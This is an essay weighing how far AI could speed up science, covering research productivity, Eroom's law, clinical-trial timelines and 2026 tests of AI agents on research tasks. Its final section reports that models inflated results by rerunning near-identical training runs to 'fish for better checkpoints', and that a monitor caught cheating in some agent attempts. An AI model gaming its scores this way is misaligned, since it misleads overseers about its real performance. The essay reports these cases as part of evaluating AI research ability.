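CRISPR also fits Amodei's third pattern. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university had hardly any money or laboratory space for him. Gilles Vergnaud, whose group published one of the other 2005 papers, worked for the French defence ministry on tracing biological weapons. Danisco wanted to protect its yogurt cultures. But all of them benefited from expensive work by others. Mojica could not have done his search without public databases that governments had spent heavily to fill.

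Counting successes is also a poor way to judge which kind of project works best, because most projects are small. Suppose 900 small projects each have a 1% chance of success and 100 large ones each have a 5% chance. On average, nine of the 14 successes would come from small projects, even though each large project was five times as likely to succeed.

*Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), is the best large study. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it built on. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams developed existing ideas. This supports Amodei's view that new directions don't come from concentrated resources, but it doesn't show how often small teams fail.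 Millions of AI copies could at least try many neglected ideas, as long as trying them took few resources.

### What happened when the number of researchers grew

The research workforce has grown enormously, and this growth is a partial test of what adding researchers achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) divides the rate of progress in a field by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

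For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth had not. Growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. It fell about 7% a year for computer chips, the source of the 18-fold figure mentioned earlier, and about 3.5% a year for new drugs. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in research productivity for most of the crops they studied, and for years of life saved from cancer and heart disease.

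Without the extra researchers, progress would presumably have slowed much more. But fitting a century of progress into ten years may take even more research than the earlier estimate of 32 times today's amount, which assumed that the number of researchers would grow by 2% a year. If research has to grow by 3.5% a year to keep the pace steady, as the drug figures suggest, AI would have to do about 90 times as much as people do today. At 5% a year, it would have to do nearly 300 times as much.

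Powerful AI might manage this. McCarty puts the number of life scientists in the United States at more than 500,000. A million AI copies working at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people, about 20 times the number of those scientists. Five million copies at 100 times human speed would do the thinking of about 1,000 times that number. But the effort that Bloom and colleagues measured includes equipment and experiments, while extra copies provide only thinking.

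Other economists have questioned whether ideas are getting harder to find. Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity naturally rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. A falling growth rate would then be normal, though it would still take many more researchers to produce a similar yearly gain. Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. They found that patents per researcher had increased and that the link between patents and growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If they are right, the figures for the whole economy are weaker evidence about science than Bloom and colleagues thought. However, patent counts are a poor measure of discoveries like CRISPR, and the objection doesn't explain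 the figures for chips or drugs.

### Eroom's law

The decline is steepest in medicine. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research roughly halved every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of about 100-fold. Jack Scannell and his co-authors named the pattern Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip.

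Research tools improved greatly over the same period. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Scannell tells Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that drugs per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010, so the decline has stopped but not clearly reversed.

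Scannell gives several causes. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, and companies used to respond to problems by spending more. The cause most relevant to Amodei's argument is that companies overestimated the value of testing huge numbers of molecules.

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to show why. A drug company tests candidates on cells or animals, keeps the ones that score best and hopes they also work in people. The test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict results in people, which the model measures as a correlation, ρ. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks candidates perfectly, and one with a ρ of 0 does no better than chance. The model assumes that scores and true results both follow bell curves, so a candidate with score y has an expected true result of ρy, with variance 1 − ρ² around it.

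Suppose that one candidate in 100 would really work in people. The model gives the following chances that a selected candidate is one of them:

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Keeping the best 1 in 1,000 | Keeping the best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates. With a very poor test, the extra candidates make almost no difference. Scannell and Bosley found that a gain of 0.1 in ρ can offset testing 10 or even 100 times fewer candidates, although most people in the industry would dismiss such a small gain as noise. Adding mediocre tests doesn't solve the problem either. In one of their examples, a single test with a ρ of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three successive tests with a ρ of 0.6 find one for every 70.

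They suspect that the best tests have been falling out of use because they succeeded in finding good drugs. Once a disease has good drugs, companies move on to others, such as Alzheimer's, for which the animal models are much worse. In the early 1970s, for example, researchers looking for drugs to reduce stomach acid tried them on live animals. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but it was very informative because it showed the effect on acid, the amount of drug in the body and the side effects all at once.

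### Why Eroom's law supports both sides

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, cites Eroom's law as evidence against optimism like Amodei's. She argues that if better science is a rough stand-in for more intelligence, medicine has already had an enormous increase in intelligence while producing fewer drugs per dollar.

Eroom's law is a fair warning about tools that speed up one part of the work, but most of the gains behind it were in quantity. Testing ten times as many molecules on a bad model of a disease is not an intelligent way to look for drugs. The Scannell and Bosley model suggests that drug discovery depends mostly on good decisions, and that a slightly better way of choosing drug candidates is worth a huge amount of extra testing. This finding strongly supports the case for high returns to intelligence. Amodei hopes that AI will develop cell models, animal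 models or simulations that predict human results more accurately.

Whether AI can do so is much less certain. Researchers need results from people to know whether a test predicts them, and these results are scarcest for the diseases with no good drugs. An AI that learns from bad models reproduces their faults, which Scannell says "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He calls the wilder forecasts about AI and drugs preposterous, but he is enthusiastic about companies that get the biology right first and then use AI to do more of it.

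A country of geniuses could overcome some of the obstacles. Scannell says academics rarely check how well a mouse model matches the human disease, because the work is long and dull and doesn't get into *Nature*. Companies hesitate to pay for better models because competitors can copy the drug target as soon as the first results come out. Millions of AI workers wouldn't get bored or worry about their careers. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 across many diseases could do more for medicine than all the extra molecules they designed.

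### Better researchers, and not only more of them

History mostly shows the effect of adding more researchers of the usual kind, and no country has ever had a million exceptional ones arrive at once. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024) that the profession took in people with less talent for research as it grew, and that this explains part of the fall in output per researcher. If they are right, Bloom and colleagues' figures understate what the same number of exceptional people would have added.

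An AI could also know far more than any person. CRISPR editing brought together two fields that had little contact, the study of unusual DNA repeats in microbes and the search for a way to cut human genes at chosen places. Biologists in the second field had known since the mid-1990s that a cut makes editing far more efficient, and had spent years building a new protein for every target. An AI that knew both fields might have proposed using CRISPR for this in 2005, three years before anyone did.

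The missing RNA that Charpentier and Vogel found in 2011 is an even better example. Charpentier's computer searches had already flagged the right region of the genome, next to the CRISPR repeats, but she had no good way to follow it up. The RNA contains 25 letters that almost perfectly complement the repeats, and this match was visible in the bacterium's genome, published in 2001. A sufficiently good analyst might have noticed it as soon as researchers took an interest in the repeats, which would have saved several years of waiting for faster sequencing. Someone would still have had to delete the RNA from living bacteria to see whether the system stopped working.

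## Clinical trials and the institutions around them

If a country of geniuses had worked out CRISPR several years early, somebody would still have had to test the resulting treatments in people. In 2024 Amodei assumed that a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. In 2026 it typically takes about seven to ten years.

### How long trials take

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. The lengths below are averages for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates, for 2014–2023, come from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

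| Stage | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

Companies therefore start about 15 programmes for every one that reaches the market.

Other estimates of the total vary, partly because researchers choose different drugs and start counting at different points. In June 2026 Amodei gave seven to eight years as typical. *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, puts the median for 2025 at ten years. An IQVIA executive writes in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) that the median had fallen to 8.9 years in 2024 before rising again.

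Regulators spend very little of this time reviewing applications. According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Trials got longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. Recruiting patients is a large part of the delay. It took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If each of the three phases took that long, recruitment would take about four years in total. Drugs also sit idle between trials while companies decide what to do next, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025.

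### The COVID vaccines

Amodei's best example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which he says took nine months and arguably should have taken two. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, an analysis of ten years of European approvals, found a similar speed. The fastest products were two COVID vaccines, one of them Pfizer and BioNTech's, at eight months each.

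Much of the work on mRNA was complete when the pandemic began, including some human trials (Fortune, 2021). Developers around the world tried many kinds of vaccine at once, with varying results. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and companies overlapped phases they would normally have run one after another.

High infection rates also made the trials faster. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial enrolled about 44,000 people, and its headline result was based on only 170 cases of COVID, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Those cases appeared within months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the companies would have needed about ten times as long to collect them, or ten times as many volunteers.

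A normal trial probably couldn't have finished in two months. The two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. A faster trial would have required regulators to rely on antibody levels or scientists to infect volunteers on purpose. Either might have been justified in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day, but few regulators would take the same risk with a new cholesterol pill.

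The European data also cover similar products developed without an emergency. The median medicine for an infectious disease took 7.3 years, and the slowest, an antibiotic for skin infections called oritavancin, took 18.6 years. Doctors can usually tell within weeks whether an antibiotic has cured a skin infection, so biology explains very little of that time. One company applied for approval in 2008 and withdrew, and the manufacturing process needed several changes. The COVID vaccines are therefore good evidence that people can remove years of delay when they badly want to, but weaker evidence that an excellent drug will get through the ordinary system quickly on its own.

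### Why better drugs need smaller trials

Amodei argues more generally that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether it does more good than harm.

The statistics support him. Suppose that half of the patients in a trial get the drug, half get a placebo, and researchers compare the average result in each group. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

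n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the standardised effect, the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Since d is squared, a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients.

A small trial also fills faster. The table shows the total length of a trial if hospitals recruit 20 patients a month, both for a disease in which the result appears after one month and for one in which it takes three years.

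| Standardised effect | Patients in each group | Months to recruit both groups | Total months, one-month outcome | Total months, three-year outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 39 | 40 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 10 | 11 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 38.5 |

A drug that works four times as well gets through the trial about 11 times as fast if the outcome is measured after one month, but only about twice as fast if it is measured after three years. Even a perfect drug would need three years in the second case. Amodei's argument is therefore strong for infections and many cancers, but weak for diseases that develop slowly.

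Safety doesn't follow the formula either. In the smallest trial in the table, 25 people take the drug, and even if none of them has a stroke, the true risk of one could be as high as 11%. To be reasonably sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people to take the drug with none of them experiencing it, however well the drug works. A patient dying of cancer may accept that uncertainty. But Amodei also expects drugs that prevent Alzheimer's and slow ageing, and many of the people taking them would be healthy.

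Past experience suggests that better drugs do move through trials faster, though nowhere near as fast as he assumed. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs that companies had developed using a personalised strategy, such as choosing patients whose tumours have a particular mutation, to other cancer drugs. The personalised drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, or nearly five years, while the others spent 93.5 months.

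Some studies have found a smaller effect from official fast tracks. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, rare-disease treatments with either of two kinds of US fast-track status took 7.2 years to reach an application for approval, compared with 8.2 years for the rest. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports a larger saving, of about three years, for drugs that receive accelerated approval. Regulators give these advantages to the drugs that look most promising, so some of the difference may be due to the drugs themselves. One treatment in the first study, a lung cancer drug called adagrasib, took only 2.9 years, which is unusually fast for a drug outside a pandemic but still almost three times Amodei's figure.

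### Success and speed

In February 2026, Patel pointed out to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose they took a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, criticised the exchange in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although it is Patel's in the transcript. The error hardly matters, because Amodei had used the same figure in his 2024 essay.

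Teslo's main objection is that Amodei treats a trial's success rate and its speed as the same thing. The success rate is the chance that the drug turns out to be safe and effective, and the speed is the calendar time it takes to find out. AI that designs better molecules raises the success rate, but hospitals still have to recruit patients, ship vials and follow everyone up. The early evidence fits her view. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) finds that small companies using AI have recently had unusually high success in Phase I, but finds no sign that the industry as a whole has become faster.

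Her distinction is right, but the sample-size formula shows that the two aren't completely independent. If a drug is more likely to work because its effect is larger, its trials can be smaller. But a drug that is certain to work still needs a large trial if its effect is small.

A higher success rate would also be valuable without any gain in speed. If every candidate worked, companies could start the same number of programmes as now and get 15 times as many drugs. But failures currently limit the number of late-stage trials. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, only about 13 reach Phase III. If all 100 did, companies would have to run more than seven times as many Phase III trials, which are the largest and most expensive. If the new drugs were also twice as effective, each trial would need a quarter as many patients, and the total number of patients would only roughly double. Whether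 AI would "jam" the system, as Amodei fears, therefore depends heavily on how strong the drugs' effects are.

### Osteoporosis

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. It has an unusually good animal model. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way as these women, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases in the data she uses. The rat model has the high predictive validity that Scannell and Bosley wanted, and that Amodei hopes AI will bring to other diseases.

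Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage trials. Teslo blames the outcome these trials measure (the endpoint), which is fractures. People with weak bones don't break them often, and when they do, the cause may be an accident such as tripping on a rug. A Phase III trial therefore typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

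It is easy to see where such numbers come from. When an event either happens to a patient or doesn't, the formula for each group becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of untreated patients who have a fracture, and p₂ is the share of treated patients who do. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients break a bone each year, and that the drug prevents 30% of fractures. After three years, p₁ is 3% and p₂ is 2.1%, so the trial needs about 9,600 people in total. If the drug prevented 80% of fractures, the trial would need about 950.

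Researchers could also shorten the trials by enrolling more patients. A one-year trial would need about 29,000 patients for the weaker drug and about 2,900 for the stronger one. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore not absurd even for osteoporosis, provided that the drug is extraordinarily good and starts to work almost at once. Working that quickly is difficult for a drug that has to rebuild bone. Osteoporosis trials also have to compare new drugs with existing treatments, which already prevent some fractures and so leave fewer to count.

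Companies may also have lost interest because several existing treatments are cheap, so a new drug would have to be much better to earn back a billion dollars. But Teslo cites broader evidence that long trials put investors off. Research from 2015 found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Regulators accepted quicker measures in place of survival in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The same research estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI improved drugs but left trials as they are, money would flow to diseases whose trials give quick results and away from ageing.

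### Trials as a source of data

Teslo also argues that trials do more than confirm what scientists already believe. Large Phase III trials mostly validate a drug, but researchers run small early trials to learn how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells in dishes and from animals. Teslo doubts that they could predict human results with near-certainty without far more human data, which only trials can provide. The speed of trials therefore limits how quickly better models and better trials can build on each other.

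Some Asimov Press readers who replied to her essay thought she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. One argued that a system at least as clever as the best researchers might invent accurate simulations, or grow replacement organs to test drugs on, and get answers 100 times faster than a trial would. If the system could be 99% sure that the results would carry over to people, trials might take only a couple of years. The reader also saw no need for 15 years of further study if every patient with a chronic disease was perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug.

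This is a good answer to the claim that AI can never do without slow human data. But somebody would have to check the 99% figure. A simulation would have to predict about 300 results in a row without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it is wrong no more than 1% of the time. Companies launched only 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. Researchers could instead test the simulation on past trials, since Chancellor's data alone cover 10,954 programmes. However, an AI that had read the published results might remember them. Past trials would also be a poor test of its predictions for entirely new kinds of treatment, the kind Amodei most hopes for.

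### Amodei's proposals

By June 2026, Amodei was asking governments for help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI may soon replace many slow, expensive steps in drug testing, and that regulators should decide now what evidence would convince them to accept it. Amodei lists six areas where this could apply:

- modelling how the body processes a drug and how the drug affects the body
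- predicting whether a drug is poisonous, so that companies don't have to test it on several species of animal
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials can compare fewer of them
- using large datasets to check biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease
- "synthetic control arms", which use data in place of some of the patients who would otherwise get a placebo
- surrogate endpoints, which are earlier markers that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about

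He also wants agencies to consider more radical forms of accelerated approval, because he expects many treatments that work really well to appear "out of the blue". The first three changes would mostly save time in early development. Synthetic control arms would speed up recruitment. Of the six, only surrogate endpoints, with the biomarkers they rely on, would shorten the wait for outcomes that take a long time to appear.

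The list annoyed at least one biologist. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous guest post published by Cremieux, asks whether Amodei really believes drug companies have never thought of synthetic controls. The author says these are hard to construct and less convincing than randomly assigning patients to groups, and that companies spending $100 million on a Phase III trial have probably chosen the dose with care. The author also thinks researchers have to sample slowly from real biology, however much intelligence is available. There may be 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules, and a perfect one could exist without anyone being able to find it by reasoning.

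Replacing a trial's whole placebo group with records of past patients, a form of synthetic control, could make the trial much smaller. If researchers knew exactly how untreated patients would do, a trial of a drug with a standardised effect of 0.4 would need 49 people instead of 196. But people who volunteer for a trial may be healthier than those in the records. If the volunteers would have done just 0.2 standard deviations better even without treatment, a useless drug would appear to work about 29% of the time, instead of the usual 2.5%. Enrolling more patients would make this false positive more likely, because it would reduce random error but not the bias. Synthetic controls are safest when the drug's effect is far larger than any plausible difference between the groups, which is the situation Amodei expects.

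The complaint about dosage is less persuasive. The FDA started Project Optimus in 2021 because it thought cancer drug developers often chose doses that were too high. Expensive trials evidently don't guarantee a good dose. The author also partly misses what Amodei is asking for. A company may know how to replace an animal test with a simulation and still run the test because the regulator requires it.

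### Surrogate endpoints

In osteoporosis, for example, a surrogate endpoint could make trials much smaller. Researchers can measure bone density in every patient instead of waiting for the few who break a bone. If a drug improved density by 0.4 standard deviations, 196 patients would be enough by the first formula, compared with 9,600 in the fracture trial.

The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint took 12 years. The evidence was scattered among companies that had run separate trials, and nobody had much reason to pay for combining it, because any competitor can use an endpoint once regulators accept it. The official process was also long and hard to follow. Teslo, who wrote a case study of the effort, says scientific ability wasn't the problem. A country of geniuses could have analysed the data quickly, but only after persuading the companies to hand them over.

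Regulators have reasons to be careful. Sodium fluoride was once a promising treatment for osteoporosis. In a four-year trial that B. Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, it increased bone density in the spine by 35%. But it did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had more fractures elsewhere, apparently because the new bone was of poor quality. Bone density can be a misleading guide to fracture risk for one type of drug even if it is reliable for another. AI might make this problem harder to manage, since Amodei expects it to create entirely new forms of therapy.

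One of the Asimov Press readers worried that companies would advertise drugs based on a bad marker and that regulators might become corrupt. Another was happy for some drugs to work less well than hoped if that meant more drugs overall. That trade-off may be reasonable for a deadly disease with no treatment, but it's worse when patients would give up an older drug that works.

Amodei says that surrogate endpoints are especially important for ageing and neurodegenerative diseases, but endpoints for these conditions are also the hardest to validate. To show that a marker predicts a benefit, researchers need trials in which a treatment changed both the marker and the outcome. Osteoporosis has many such trials, but ageing has none, because nobody has yet shown that a drug slows it in people.

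### Faster early trials

Teslo also supports surrogate endpoints, but she puts more emphasis on getting drugs into small human trials quickly. Her model is Australia, where a hospital's ethics committee reviews most early trials and the researchers notify the national regulator. The regulator can inspect a trial or stop it, but it doesn't repeat the committee's scientific review. In the United States, a Phase I trial typically needs both an ethics review and an application to the FDA. Teslo's informal interviews with people in the industry suggest that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast.

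If an early trial takes six months to set up and 12 months to run, halving the set-up time would cut the total from 18 months to 15, so eight rounds instead of six would fit into ten years. The gain is modest, but it would come at the stage where researchers learn the most. Teslo would still let the FDA intervene in risky cases such as new gene therapies.

Her plan and Amodei's would work well together. His relies mostly on AI becoming good enough to replace experiments on people, while hers would help even if that doesn't happen, and would produce the data that his requires.

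### What intelligence can't decide

The delays in testing a drug have different causes, and cleverness helps with some much more than others.

| Delay | Main cause | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a slow outcome, such as a longer life | Biology | A reliable surrogate endpoint, if one exists |
| Waiting for rare events, such as fractures | Biology and cost | A stronger drug or more participants |
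| Looking for rare side effects | Statistics | More participants, or approval with close monitoring afterwards |
| Recruiting patients | Institutions | Smaller trials, more sites, better ways of finding patients |
| Gaps between trials | Institutions | Quicker decisions, or phases that overlap |
| Getting permission to start, and final review | Institutions | Changes to the rules, more capacity |

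Companies could fix some institutional delays without a new law. AI can already help them find patients, draft documents and plan the next trial before the current one ends. OpenAI, which has an incentive to be optimistic, cites an estimate that such tools could cut the time in trials by more than 20%. A 20% cut would bring ten years down to eight. If AI also produced drugs as well targeted as the best cancer treatments, five years might become normal, and three might be possible for the best drugs. A drug that the country of geniuses discovered in its first few years could then reach patients within the decade. Fitting Amodei's "few tries" into that decade would be much harder, because each late failure would take three to five years.

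Getting close to one year would require governments to let trial phases overlap, accept less evidence about side effects before approval, and trust markers and simulations. They did some of this for COVID, so it's clearly possible, but they did it because the pandemic had closed schools and filled hospitals. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI might help to improve the trial system. It could certainly draft better rules and show the drawbacks of the present ones, but it can't decide for the public how much risk is acceptable.

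Teslo describes a dinner at which someone from an AI laboratory told her not to worry, because AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". She compares medicine to housing, which remains scarce even though people have known how to build houses for centuries. Another of her examples is the baby known as KJ, for whom scientists made a personalised gene-editing treatment. OpenAI says this took only six months, but Teslo reports that the scientists can't easily repeat it for another child. They have the science, but manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulation.

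Still, the political obstacles depend partly on how good the drugs are. AIDS activists pressed the FDA to speed up access to treatments in the late 1980s, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. A pill that cured Alzheimer's in a small trial would create far more pressure than another drug that slowed it slightly. Reform also doesn't have to happen everywhere at once. Teslo points to China as evidence that faster trials help an industry grow. Chinese biotechnology companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that big Western drug companies make, up from none a decade ago.

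Some parts of the prediction depend on reform much more than others. Discovering treatments for most diseases within ten years doesn't require reform, but getting many of them through trials in that time probably does. Amodei now says that AI will overwhelm the system without it. For ageing, even the most willing regulator would have to choose between waiting decades and trusting a marker that nobody had been able to check.

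## Controlled tests of AI on research tasks

A clinical trial takes years no matter how clever its designers are, but a machine-learning experiment can finish in half an hour. If more intelligence speeds up any research, it should speed up research done on computers, where experiments involve little waiting. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving AI systems a research problem and comparing their results with those of human researchers.

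### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could independently match a human discovery. The discovery was SDPO, a recent training method in which an AI model learns from its own past mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

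On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods to get this result. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because scores vary by chance. If a new method scores the same as the old one on average, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically come out about 1.5 points ahead.

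The models clearly lacked a good new idea, but they also fell short in execution. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when the testers gave it the paper to read. A shortage of experiments seems a less likely cause, since the first two models spent some of theirs on reruns that produced no new information.

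### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a vaguer task. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent (an AI system that uses tools and works through many steps on its own) running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to pay for model use, and separate credits for GPUs. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

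They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1, a "strong reject". The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early thinking in them.

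The agents' judgement was much worse. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and dropped the ideas that failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that none could work. The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to start again, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

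They could have afforded to, because both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same faults. Extended reasoning did help, though. In earlier trial runs without it, the papers were so poor that the team didn't ask the authors to grade them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the same faults mostly reappeared when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a broader test, with 25 machine-learning problems and 12 hours for each. The agents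 had to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models fell below the target.

Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the model could have done without them.

### Ten measurable problems

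AI did much better in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The score was based on the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour, and measured what share of that gap the method closed.

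The agents usually tried 150 to 200 methods per problem. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for "reward hacking", which means exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the researchers earned $150.

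The human researchers had a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test their ideas and improve them. The agents would have made about 20 attempts in 6.4 hours at their rate of 150 methods in 48 hours, while each human proposal was a single attempt. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while human proposals averaged 20%. This compares the best of many AI attempts with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

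Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. Their monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of attempts. Usually the agent had rerun the same method to try for a lucky score, as Fable 5 and Sol had done. But luck can't explain most of the improvement, since the methods also worked on the unseen tests and on larger models.

Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own, which suggests that the agents needed little human guidance on this kind of problem. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

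An earlier Anthropic study had a similar result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. According to Anthropic, nine agents closed 97% of the measured gap in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because existing tests could measure success. An agent with mediocre judgement can do well if it can use a new score every half hour to correct its work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received only written reviews, which listed serious and trivial faults together, so the agents had to work out what to change.

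Having a score to aim for can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's models had one too. Each of those models also received 3,000 GPU-hours of computing power, 40 times the 75 GPU-hours that 150 half-hour training runs take.

The starting point probably mattered more. The small models had a lot of room for improvement, and the agents could use any published method. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Epoch AI asked for a new method that beat an already strong one. It also compared the AI's work with a finished research project, whereas Chen and colleagues compared it with at most a day's work.

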